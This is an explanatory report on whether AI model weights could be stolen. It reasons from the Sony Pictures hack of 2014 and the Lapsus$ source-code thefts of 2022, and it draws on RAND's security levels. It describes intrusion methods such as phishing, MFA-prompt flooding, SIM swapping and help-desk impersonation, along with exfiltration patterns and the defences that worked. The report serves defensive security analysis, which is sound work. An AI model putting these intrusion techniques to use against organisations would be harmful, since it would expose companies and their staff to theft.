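# What thefts of films, source code and chip designs show about stealing AI model weights

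## Why compare the theft of films and source code with the theft of model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A program combines them with the user's text to compute each answer, so anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The weights are stored as files, which people can copy like any others. Copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission is called exfiltration. For several years, AI companies and governments have worried that criminals or a foreign state will exfiltrate a leading model's weights.

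Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, but many thefts of other large, valuable files are. Hackers copied Sony Pictures' data in 2014. In 2022, others took source code, the human-readable text from which a program is built, from Nvidia and Samsung. Unreleased films, unfinished games, chip designs and Windows source code have also leaked. These cases bear on whether the size of model weights protects them, and whether a company can keep them secret when many staff and suppliers must handle them.

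### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, argued that a model's weights are the product of everything expensive in its development: computing power, training data and the developer's improvements to its methods. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and pays only to run the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

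The thief also escapes the developer's control, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A company can monitor what customers ask a model on its own servers, but not what anyone asks a copy running elsewhere. Whoever holds the weights can also train the model a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

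One objection is that models age quickly, so a stolen one soon loses its value. Nevo replied that this depends on the thief's purpose. If a state stole a model for economic advantage, the model would lose value over time, though the theft might still save the state years. Someone who wants to do a particular terrible thing needs only a model that can help with it, and the stolen model can still help after a better one is released months later.

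Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND noted that guarding any particular copy is then pointless. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model ranked thirteenth among all models, open and closed, on a leaderboard based on users' real working sessions. A thief who steals a closed model therefore gains only its advantage over the best free one.

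That difference still seems to be worth a lot of effort. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and FBI had warned that China-based companies were distilling leading US models, which means training their own models on the US models' outputs. Distillation doesn't involve taking the weights, so the warning is evidence of demand for the capabilities but little evidence of how often anyone tries to steal the weights.

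### How large the file is

The size of a set of weights is roughly the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Developers can choose how precisely to store each number, so the same model could take up 4 TB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter or 1 TB at 4 bits (half a byte).

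We can check this arithmetic against Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which implies 1.4 TB. The programmer Simon Willison put the released files at 1.56 TB, about 11% more (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). MXFP4 also stores a shared 8-bit scaling number for every block of 32 weights, which raises the estimate to about 1.49 TB. The rest of the difference probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores more precisely. The simple formula is good enough for a rough estimate.

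Other recent open models fall in the same range. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the newer Kimi also has 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 5.6 TB at 16 bits by 问舟's figures. The smaller French model described in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) would need 2 TB at 16 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

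The companies with the strongest closed models mostly do not publish parameter counts. RAND relied on an outside estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes, and expected later models to be substantially larger. A few terabytes is therefore a reasonable working figure for a leading closed model, but it is a guess based on open models and could be several times too low. A thief with access to a 16-bit file and some computing power could also round the numbers to 4 bits before sending them out, which would cut the data to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality.

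### Why older thefts are relevant

By early 2024, RAND could identify only one leak, or arguably two, of a model that ranked among the best of its day, which is too few cases to generalise from.

RAND, however, listed 38 ways an attacker might reach a company's weights, and only five were specific to AI systems. The other 33 included tricking staff out of passwords, exploiting unpatched software, finding a forgotten and poorly guarded copy, going through a supplier and bribing an employee. Thieves have used nearly all of these on other targets, and RAND drew its evidence from those cases. One example is Microsoft, which spent heavily on security but still suffered a severe breach, losing source code to Lapsus$, an extortion group that stole data and demanded payment for not publishing it.

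Weights are also a definite file, like a film or a body of source code. No engineer can memorise a terabyte of numbers, so whoever steals weights has to move that file, as the thief of an unreleased film does. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes an AI company's other secrets, such as the tricks that make its training efficient, as spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so that a short conversation can give one away.

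### Four features to compare

Films, game source code, chip designs and model weights differ in four main ways that affect how easily each one leaks and how much harm follows.

A larger file takes longer to send and is easier to notice in network traffic. RAND based its analysis on the assumption that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying "easier to monitor or prevent". Its experts disagreed sharply about how far a company could exploit this by limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

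The more people who can read a model's weights, the more likely a leak becomes. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a simple calculation. Suppose that 50 employees can read the full weights, and that the company is 98% confident that each of them won't leak the file. If they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The 98% is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9%, the chance is 95% for 50 employees and 37% for 1,000.

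RAND's experts disagreed about how many people need such access to weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND itself concluded that most uses do not require anyone to read the raw file, since staff can send requests to a model through software without seeing the weights. Film editors, by contrast, have to work with the film itself. In practice, developers may not restrict access this tightly. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said that they sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

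These thefts differ in whether part of the stolen material is valuable alone. Ten minutes of an unreleased film can spoil the plot, and one file of source code can contain a password. A random tenth of a model's weights is probably close to worthless, because every answer depends on calculations across the whole network. Even Kimi K3, which uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", for each token, uses different ones for different tokens. A thief who loses the connection halfway through copying a film archive may therefore still have something valuable, while one copying weights may have no working model.

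The thefts differ in whether the thief can use the file as it stands. Anyone can play a film, but a chip design is of little direct use to someone without access to a factory. Weights fall between the two. 问舟 pointed out that being able to download K3.1 Pro does not mean being able to run it, because a single consumer graphics card cannot hold it. A company with a data centre would have much less difficulty. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3's release, seven providers were already selling access to it. Those providers had the developer's documentation and software support, which a thief might lack. Nevo conceded that an attacker cannot always work out a model's exact structure from its weights, but he considered this a small obstacle compared with training a model. Encryption is a bigger obstacle, because a thief who copies an encrypted file without its key cannot use it.

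### From amateurs to states

How well these protections work depends on who is trying to steal the file. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of increasing capability and defined a security level (SL) for each, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target indiscriminately | Login with a second factor; a log of who opened what |
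| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; encryption |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access; software that lets staff use weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | Hardware limits on output; four independent layers of defence |
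| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, meaning employees, contractors and suppliers' workers with legitimate access. A company could therefore meet every requirement of SL2 and still be vulnerable to theft by a disgruntled engineer. SL3 also covers extortion groups. The top two levels differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. SL4 is meant to resist the kind of operation that an agency can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the handful that a leading state cares about most. One of those operations might have the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

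RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. It has since become more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, builders could use proven technology for these sites today, provided that the operators accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun to turn SL5 into a detailed standard. Current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

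### How far to trust the public record

Reports of a theft often give a single figure for the data lost. That figure may be the claimed volume, which is what the thieves say they took; the published volume, which is what they released; or the confirmed volume, which is what the victim, a court or an investigator established. If a gang claims to have taken 1 TB and releases 200 GB, and the company admits losing "some internal files", a headline about a 1 TB theft is based only on the gang's claim.

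Extortion groups have an incentive to exaggerate how much they stole, since a victim who fears a bigger loss may pay more, but it is unclear how much they exaggerate in practice. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that private companies often try to play down what hackers took. Outsiders can measure the volume of data published, but it may not match the amount stolen. Thieves may hold material back, or pad a release with duplicates and files that were already public, and a compressed archive can be much smaller than its contents.

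A deeper problem is that some kinds of theft are more likely to become public than others. A thief who posts the files or demands a ransom draws attention to the crime, whereas a state that wants to use what it has taken benefits from keeping quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, but the cases that have become public are consistent with it. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, attackers hid a backdoor in a software supplier's updates. According to Nevo, about 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers exploited more than 200 of them and had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. The public still does not fully know what they copied.

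Lists of known thefts therefore overrepresent extortion and underrepresent spying, and the shortage of known weight thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. The lists also leave out most failed attempts, because a company that stops a suspicious upload has little reason to announce it. The known cases can show that a method of theft is possible and how it unfolded, but not how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

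## How was Sony Pictures' data copied out in 2014?

In autumn 2014 hackers broke into the network of Sony Pictures Entertainment, the Hollywood studio of the Japanese electronics company Sony. They copied films, emails and staff records, wiped about half of the studio's computers and published part of what they had taken. The fullest account of the break-in is *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit made public in September 2018, which sets out the evidence against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The affidavit had to show only probable cause, so its claims are allegations, though detailed ones. *Sony Pictures* (Elkind, 2015), an investigation for *Fortune* magazine, covers Sony's own defences and draws on more than 50 interviews and the stolen documents.

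### From one email to the whole network

Sony Pictures was preparing to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. From 2 September 2014, the hackers sent people connected with the film Facebook messages offering nude photographs of celebrities. The file they offered displayed a screensaver of a model while it installed a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return. Investigators found no clicks on the main link from Sony's internet addresses.

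An email sent to a Sony employee on 25 September seems to have worked. The sender used the name of a real executive at a real business and included a link to what looked like an advertising video. The file had "(Adobe Flash)" in its name but was a program that contacted internet addresses written into its code and waited for commands, such as to list the computer's files or collect data from its memory. Sony systems contacted one of those addresses, in China, seven times between 26 September and 6 October, six of them under the same employee's account.

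To get from one computer to the rest, the hackers stole system administrators' login details, seven sets by Elkind's account, and mapped the entire network. The malware they later used to destroy Sony's computers contained the names of about 10,000 machines. It also came with five scripts apparently written for Sony's Unix and Linux systems. Shields inferred that the hackers had explored the network covertly for some time.

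Kevin Mandia, the forensic expert Sony hired, said the hackers then moved the data out in chunks over several weeks, from different servers to various locations around the world. They took the executives' email last. The security company Flashpoint, which analysed the leaks as they appeared, found messages dated up to 23 November in the mailbox of Amy Pascal, the studio's co-chair. The hackers had emailed Sony executives to demand money on Friday 21 November, so they were still copying mail after their first threat.

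### How Sony found out

Sony's executives forwarded the demand to the FBI, but the studio did not learn of the theft until Monday 24 November, when the thieves announced it on employees' screens. In a window headed "Hacked By #GOP", for "Guardians of Peace", they threatened to release Sony's internal data and linked to a very long list of files, which Sony matched to files on its own servers. The first report came from Britain and the next from a call centre in Latin America. Sony disconnected between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations to contain the damage.

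Within an hour, the malware had erased 837 of the studio's 1,555 servers and 3,262 of its 6,797 personal computers. "Everything was down," a former employee told Slate (2015). Staff worked with pen and paper, and the studio paid its 7,000 employees by cheque.

The wiping also destroyed evidence. The malware overwrote the table that records where each file sits on a disk, and Shields wrote that investigators could not completely reconstruct what the hackers had done. The investigators could still tell from connection logs when confidential data had left.

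### What the hackers released

The films leaked first, and by 26 November five were on piracy sites. Four of these were still unreleased, including *Annie*, which was due in cinemas on 19 December. Sony confirmed from security features in the *Annie* file that it was a pre-release copy. A reader commenting on an early report by Krebs on Security (2014) suspected that the films had come from screeners, the discs that studios send to reviewers and awards voters, because Sony had already mailed out at least four of the titles. Shields wrote that the hackers stole films after entering the network, but did not explain how investigators had ruled out screeners. The hackers never released *The Interview*, although a copy was on one of the servers they disabled.

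Nine batches of documents followed in just over two weeks. The sizes below are from Flashpoint, after unpacking where it gave that figure.

| Date (December 2014) | Main contents | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Staff records | 26.4 GB |
| 3 | Passwords, security certificates, lists of computers | 1.2 GB |
| 5 | Accounts, contracts, payroll, passport scans | 162 GB |
| 8 | Mailboxes of Pascal and the head of television | 7.3 GB |
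| 10 | Anti-piracy plans and business deals | 5 GB |
| 10 | Mailbox of the general counsel | 3.8 GB |
| 13 | Acquisition proposals and strategy papers | 6.5 GB |
| 14 | Mailbox of a senior distribution executive | 5.5 GB |
| 16 | Mailboxes of the chief executive, Michael Lynton | 1.9 GB |

The harm each batch caused had little to do with its size. The 5 December batch of accounts and contracts made up about three-quarters of the total, but the mailboxes, which together came to less than 20 GB, produced most of the embarrassing headlines. The second batch was the smallest, but it contained about 500 passwords in readable form and Sony's code-signing certificates, which mark software as coming from the company. A security researcher guessed that the password to one certificate was its file name and, as a prank, used the certificate to sign a copy of the malware from the attack.

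### How much data left

The most often repeated figure for the theft is 100 TB, but its origin is unclear. The hackers told Flashpoint in late November that they had "over a dozen terabytes", and on 5 December they wrote of "tens of Terabytes". Flashpoint mentioned 100 TB only as a possibility. Another reader commenting on the Krebs on Security report said that the hackers' list of file names corresponded to 100 TB of files, which may explain the figure. If so, it measures what was on the servers the hackers could read, not how much they copied. Copying 100 TB in two months would have meant taking about 1.7 TB a day.

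The hackers published far less. Excluding the films, the nine batches total about 160 GB compressed, or 220 GB uncompressed. That is about 0.2% of 100 TB, and less than 2% of a dozen terabytes. The hackers also promised a larger "Christmas gift" of data, but it was not among the nine batches. They may have held it back or never had it.

No confirmed total is public. Shields's account of the attack gives none, although the logs that dated the transfers may also have recorded their size. The closest hint came from a spokesman for FireEye, Mandia's company, who told Elkind that with faster detection the hackers might have got one terabyte "instead of, say, taking 10". He was illustrating a sales point about FireEye's products, so 10 TB is not a reliable estimate. The evidence supports a theft of at least a few hundred gigabytes, possibly many times more.

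### How long the hackers had access

The best-supported estimate is that the hackers were in Sony's network for about two months. The successful email arrived on 25 September, and the first contact with the Chinese address came a day later, 59 days before the computers stopped working. James Comey, then the FBI's director, also dated the break-in to September. Elkind wrote that the hackers roamed the network for "more than two months", slightly longer than those dates indicate.

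Some reports in December 2014 suggested that the attackers had been inside Sony for longer. Flashpoint described "about a year" as the general view at the time, and cited a report that pointed to a compromise of Sony's media-distribution system that February. Krebs on Security noted that in early July researchers had seen malware that had the same file name as the sample in an FBI alert and contacted the same control server in Thailand. Neither report shows that the November attackers were inside Sony by then, because the February intruders could have been someone else and the July sample could have come from another victim. But the hackers erased so much that nobody can rule out an earlier break-in.

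### Could so much data leave unnoticed?

J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, called it "astounding" that the hackers had removed so much without anyone noticing. Most companies run software that raises an alarm when large files are sent to unusual destinations at unusual times. Doubts like his added support to a theory that an insider had carried the data out on portable drives, as Edward Snowden had done at the National Security Agency.

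Mandia replied that there was no evidence of this. He said that the hackers had avoided detection by sending the data in pieces, and that a theft is hard to spot among the giant files a film studio routinely transfers. Mandia was working for Sony, which preferred to describe the attack as too sophisticated for anyone to stop. But the FBI's connection logs support his claim that the data left over the network. Investigators used those logs to date the theft, which they could hardly have done if someone had physically carried the data out.

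The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that an insider was involved, because Sony was not watching parts of its network. When it moved the studio's security monitoring from an outside supplier to a corporate team in 2013, it left one firewall and 148 routers, switches and web servers unmonitored for months. Flashpoint also cited a Bloomberg report that earlier intruders had taken gigabytes of data from Sony's corporate network several times a week for a period in 2013.

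The hackers are known to have had 220 GB of Sony's data. Taking that over three weeks would mean copying about 10 GB a day, which would be easy to miss at a company that sends films between offices. It would be surprising if Sony had not noticed 100 terabytes being copied out.

### The case against North Korea

On 19 December, less than four weeks after the attack, the FBI blamed North Korea. It cited similarities to a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters, Korean language settings on the computers used to build the malware, and shared internet staging points. It also cited intelligence it would not disclose. Many security specialists were unconvinced, because hackers can plant false clues. The doubters also pointed out to Elkind that the attackers had asked for money at first and had not mentioned *The Interview* until 8 December, and that they knew Sony's network well and seemed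 to know which files would hurt the company.

The security company Norse named a few laid-off Sony employees as suspects. It presented its case to the FBI in a three-hour meeting on 29 December, and the FBI replied that it had "no credible information" pointing to anyone other than North Korea. Norse had tried to sell Sony its services three weeks before the attack. It later came to believe that North Koreans had carried out the attack with "some assistance" from former staff.

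The 2018 complaint answered several of these doubts with evidence new to the public. By then the FBI had used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. Shields reported that someone using a North Korean internet address had scanned a Sony web server on 22 September 2014, three days before the successful email. The same address was later used to access some of the Facebook accounts that had targeted the film's cast. One of those accounts was registered to an email address with many links to accounts Park had used in his own name.

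The hackers were therefore interested in the film from the start, whatever they said in public. A hijacked web server in the United States connects that early campaign to the theft. It stored the screensaver malware in September, and on 5 December the hackers used it to email another entertainment company a link to stolen Sony data. Two months inside Sony's network with administrators' passwords would explain much of what the hackers knew about it.

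The evidence is weakest for the email that let the attackers in. Its sender had opened the account through an anonymising service, and Shields connected it to the other accounts mainly through a false postal address that its owner had reused for five more accounts. One of those five led to a Facebook page that someone had visited from North Korea. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the rest. Years of overlapping accounts, devices and internet addresses would be much harder to fake than a language setting. The complaint also describes code that the Sony malware shared with later attacks, including the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

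North Korea now seems very likely to have been responsible. An insider could have helped, but the public evidence can be explained without one. The US Justice Department (2018) charged Park with two counts of conspiracy, but a trial seemed unlikely because, according to Balsamo and Tucker of the Associated Press, he was believed to be in North Korea.

### What Sony had left open

Most of what went wrong at Sony happened after the intruders had got into its network. Sony argued that no company could have stopped a foreign government, and a senior FBI official told the US Senate that the malware would probably have got past 90% of the defences in private industry. That estimate concerns only whether intruders could get in.

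With few exceptions, the studio did not separate or specially protect even its most sensitive files, so an intruder with an administrator's login could go almost anywhere. Its email system required only a password. RAND includes a second proof of identity in the lowest of its five security levels for model weights. Employees kept administrators' user names and passwords in unprotected documents with names like "Computer Passwords". When Norse's salesmen visited on 3 November, they found the information security office unlocked and empty, with its computers logged in. By then, the hackers had been inside the network for more than five weeks.

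Sony also kept far more data than it needed. Its servers held up to seven years of unencrypted email, partly because staff used email as a filing system. A plan that autumn to cut this to two years drew strong protests. The first batch of leaked files contained Social Security numbers, which Americans use as proof of identity, for 47,426 people. According to Flashpoint, only 15,232 of them were current or former Sony employees, and 3,253 of the numbers appeared more than 100 times each. Each extra copy gave the thieves another chance to find the number.

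Elkind concluded that nobody can know whether better habits would have stopped the attackers, and experts told him that Sony's security was probably no worse than that of many other companies. Ed Skoudis, who teaches defence testing at the SANS Institute, rated the attackers' skill as "pretty average". Stronger defences might have forced them to show more skill, and would at least have had a better chance of limiting the loss. For email, the loss depended mostly on how much Sony had kept.

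### What it cost

Sony put its direct costs at $41 million up to the end of March 2015. That figure left out much of the cost still to come, including repairs and lawsuits from employees whose records were exposed. The courts had combined seven of those lawsuits into a proposed class action. Leaked documents reportedly showed that the studio had more than $60 million of insurance for such attacks.

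The loss from the leaked films is harder to estimate. Flashpoint cited torrent-tracking sites that counted more than 100,000 downloads in the first weeks. Nobody knows how many of those people would otherwise have bought a ticket, and the count excludes copies that spread in other ways.

On 16 December the hackers invoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 in a warning to cinemas about showing *The Interview*. The five big American chains refused to show the film, and Sony cancelled its release. After a public outcry, Sony released it online on 24 December and in more than 300 independent cinemas the next day. By mid-2015 the film had taken over $40 million online and $12 million in cinemas, but it still lost money.

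Pascal lost her job as studio chief in early 2015 after weeks of stories about her emails, although disappointing films also counted against her. Sony began building a new network, completely separate from the old one, and expected the work to take a year. It planned to require a second proof of identity at login, limit administrators to the systems they needed for their jobs, archive email after a few weeks, and keep most other information encrypted and off the internet. These measures could not recover the data already stolen. In April 2015, WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange put the stolen emails on a searchable public site, according to The A.V. Club's June 2015 article *Report claims the Sony cyberattack was pretty much all Sony's fault*.

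## How did Lapsus$ take source code from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft?

Lapsus$ took source code from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft within about a month in early 2022. It was a loose group of criminals, some of them teenagers, with eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil. The fullest study of the group is the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and security executives. The Board found no evidence that any government was behind Lapsus$, whereas the hackers who broke into Sony very probably worked for a state.

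The group's motives are less clear. Lapsus$ said it wanted only money, but it also seemed to enjoy the attention. It announced its attacks to tens of thousands of followers on the messaging app Telegram and polled them on whom to attack next. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence of anyone paying a ransom, but other experts said some victims had paid.

The Board could not compel anyone to give evidence. Of the 12 targeted organisations it approached, six helped, four declined and two did not reply. It studied several overlapping groups together because investigators often could not tell which of them had carried out an attack. Microsoft published its own account in March 2022, based on attacks on itself and its customers.

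### How the group got in

Lapsus$ usually logged in with other people's accounts. According to Microsoft, it collected passwords with malware called Redline, bought them on criminal forums, searched for them in publicly available code, and paid employees for them after advertising openly. It also obtained access tokens, which are strings that identify a user to a system. A website issues a token after a successful login so that the user does not have to log in again for every page. A thief who copies the token can often get in as that user without a password or any second proof of identity.

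When Lapsus$ had only a password, it still had to get past that second check. Some companies sent a prompt to the employee's phone, so the group triggered prompts repeatedly, hoping the employee would eventually approve one. The Board heard that attackers sometimes did this late at night.

Other companies sent a code by text message or phone call, which attackers could intercept by SIM swapping. They got a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card they controlled, so they received the victim's codes. Phone companies legitimately move numbers this way when customers replace their handsets. Lapsus$ hijacked phone company workers' accounts and made the swaps itself. The Board also heard of shop employees who made such swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000.

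The group also phoned companies' help desks, posed as employees and asked for password resets. Microsoft said the callers sounded like native English speakers and could answer security questions such as the employee's mother's maiden name. Many companies outsource their help desks, so the person answering may never have spoken to the real employee.

Once inside, Lapsus$ used a free tool to list every user on the network and see which accounts had more access. It then searched the company's chat channels, shared documents and code repositories for the passwords to those accounts. The Board's examples from several attacks include administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet and keys to cloud servers in the chat program Slack. Sony's staff had also left passwords in ordinary documents eight years earlier. Lapsus$ exploited software flaws too, but researchers saw it use only known flaws with available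 fixes.

To steal files, the group typically connected its own computer to the victim's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted link that employees use to work from elsewhere, and downloaded them. On a monitoring system, this could look much like an employee working from home. Many companies have an alarm for logins from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time available. Microsoft found that Lapsus$ avoided this alarm by routing its traffic through servers near the target.

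### What it took

None of the three companies publicly confirmed how much data it had lost.

| Company | What Lapsus$ claimed | What it published | What the company said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Over 1 TB | About 20 GB at first, about 150 GB in total | The thieves took employee credentials and some proprietary information |
| Samsung | About 190 GB | About 190 GB | The breach involved some source code for Galaxy devices |
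| Microsoft | Part of its source code | About 37 GB | The hackers had limited access through one account |

Nvidia, the American chip designer, discovered the break-in on 23 February 2022. Lapsus$ claimed responsibility on 26 February, according to ITPro's *Hacking group leaks Nvidia data following alleged ransomware attack*, and had released a first batch of files by 1 March. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets* reported that the batch included source code and a database of employee credentials, and that the group claimed to have had administrator access for a week. Copying 1 TB in a week requires a steady 13 megabits per second, which is within the capacity of many home broadband connections, so the claim is possible but not confirmed by this calculation.

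The credentials came from about 71,000 accounts, nearly four times Nvidia's workforce of 18,100 in October 2020. PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* inferred that the list included former staff. Nvidia had stored the passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that nobody can read, but an attacker can scramble a guess in the same way and see whether it matches. *NVIDIA Data Breach*, an entry on the leak-tracking site Have I Been Pwned, records that hackers cracked many of the passwords.

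The group's demands kept changing. It first asked for money, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*. It then turned to a limiter that Nvidia had built into some graphics cards to slow down cryptocurrency mining without affecting games. In a message quoted by Sophos, a security company, Lapsus$ threatened to leak a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia removed the limiter from its 30 series cards. On 1 March it also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers, the software that lets a computer control a graphics card, permanently open source, and gave the company until 4 March. It also offered to sell a way around the limiter, at a price the Board put at $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. Shortly before the deadline, SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia had not agreed to any of the demands.

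Nvidia said in a statement that it had strengthened its network, called in outside experts and told the police, according to ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. It said it expected no disruption to its business and had found no ransomware, the malware that locks files until the victim pays. HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* reports that Lapsus$ claimed Nvidia had hacked it back and put ransomware on the group's machines, but nobody appears to have confirmed this.

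The 150 GB that Lapsus$ eventually published is about 15% of what it claimed to have. It is also less than the hardware folder, which the group said was 250 GB, according to Digital Trends. Lapsus$ may have exaggerated, held files back or compressed them. Some reports ignored the difference between the claimed and published volumes. In early March, ITPro's *Nvidia hackers leak 190GB of data allegedly stolen from Samsung* said that the group had "distributed 1TB" of Nvidia's data.

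Lapsus$ published Samsung's files on 4 March, the day of Nvidia's deadline. This was less than a week after the first Nvidia release (Dissent, 2022, *Hackers leak 190GB of alleged Samsung data, source code*). The files were available by torrent, where people who download a file also pass it on to others, and more than 400 computers were soon sharing them. According to ITPro, they included code for unlocking Galaxy phones by fingerprint or face, code that runs when a phone starts, and programs for the protected part of the processor that handles sensitive operations.

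Samsung said the theft did not include personal information about customers or employees, and that it expected no effect on its business. It is unclear whether Lapsus$ had demanded anything from Samsung before the leak. The files were also believed to include confidential code from Qualcomm, the American chip company, which would mean that the break-in at Samsung exposed another company's code as well.

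Later that month, Lapsus$ released what it said was Microsoft's source code for more than 250 projects. Microsoft said the hackers had used the methods described in its account of the group, and the intrusion had not involved customers' code or data. Its security team was already investigating the compromised account when Lapsus$ boasted publicly about the theft. The boast made the team act faster, and the team cut the hackers off mid-operation. Microsoft did not say how much more they could have taken, but a spy who kept quiet would presumably have had more time.

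Microsoft also said that it did not rely on keeping its code secret, so other people seeing it did not increase the risk. That can be reasonable for a software company, since many secure programs have public code, but it would not work for the developer of a closed AI model.

Other reported volumes deserve more suspicion. The Board's list of thefts combines press reports, attackers' claims and victims' disclosures. According to one entry, attackers stole more than 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) from a phone company. Copying that much in a month would take a continuous rate of about 31 gigabits per second, more than 2,000 times the rate needed for the claimed Nvidia theft. The figure is more believable as the amount of data the attackers could reach.

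### Arrests and successors

City of London Police announced seven arrests on 24 March 2022. Five days later, Lapsus$ said it was "back from vacation" and posted a screenshot of more stolen data. Police charged two juveniles on 1 April. In September they arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire after new attacks, including the leak of the unfinished game Grand Theft Auto VI, and in October Brazilian police arrested another suspected member. The FBI last saw the group active in September 2022 and told the Board that the arrests were probably why it stopped.

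In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers, aged 18 and 17, had taken part in the group's hacking. A judge later sent the older one to a secure hospital indefinitely and gave the younger one a youth rehabilitation order.

In 2025, after Lapsus$ itself was gone, criminals calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters threatened to publish data from dozens of companies' accounts with Salesforce, which runs customer databases for other businesses. In some of those thefts, a caller posing as IT support had persuaded an employee to grant access. The shared name is weak evidence that the same people were involved, but the calls show that deceiving staff by telephone, as Lapsus$ had done, still worked three years later.

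### Which defences worked

The Board concluded that cheap methods had repeatedly worked against some of the best-resourced companies in the world. An attacker with little skill could buy credentials and start an attack with a few thousand dollars. Expensive software for protecting employees' computers did little good once an attacker had talked an employee into handing over a login, and the Board warned that advanced products could not replace basic precautions.

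Some targets repelled the attackers or recovered quickly. The most resilient form of login used FIDO2, a standard in which a hardware key, or a chip in the user's device, proves the user's identity to a particular website. Neither works on an imitation of that site, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. Prompts that made the employee type in a number shown on the login screen were safer than a simple "approve" button, though an attacker could still trick someone into entering the number. Lapsus$ once used its access to an American phone company to try to take over the phone numbers of FBI and Defense Department staff, but failed because those accounts had extra protection.

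Organisations also did better when they noticed odd account activity quickly and had rehearsed their response. Lapsus$ was known to join victims' emergency calls and listen to the people trying to remove it. Companies that had set up a separate channel in advance could talk without being overheard.

This evidence comes largely from interviews with organisations that chose to talk, and the Board did not compare otherwise similar companies with and without each defence. The case for hardware keys is still strong, because it is clear why they defeat fake login pages and intercepted codes. Companies that use them still need a careful help desk, because the attackers sometimes registered their own devices as a victim's second proof of identity. One company responded by checking employees' faces on video before resetting a login.

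Suppliers were another weakness. In January 2022 an attacker took over the computer of a customer support contractor at an outsourcing firm, then used the contractor's access to reach the internal tools of the firm's client, a service provider. The attacker's real targets were the provider's customers. Some organisations told the Board that they had never included outsourcing firms in their risk assessments, even though those firms had access to sensitive systems.

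The Board recommended that companies stop using text messages and phone calls for login checks and move towards logins without passwords. They should require a phishing-resistant proof of identity, such as a hardware key, before every sensitive action, so that a stolen session would not be enough to carry it out. It also said companies should use contracts to hold suppliers to similar standards. Phone companies should treat a SIM swap as a highly privileged operation and let customers lock their numbers, and US regulators should penalise lax controls. The Board also suggested that Congress consider funding programmes to steer young people away from computer crime.

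### Would stronger attackers succeed now?

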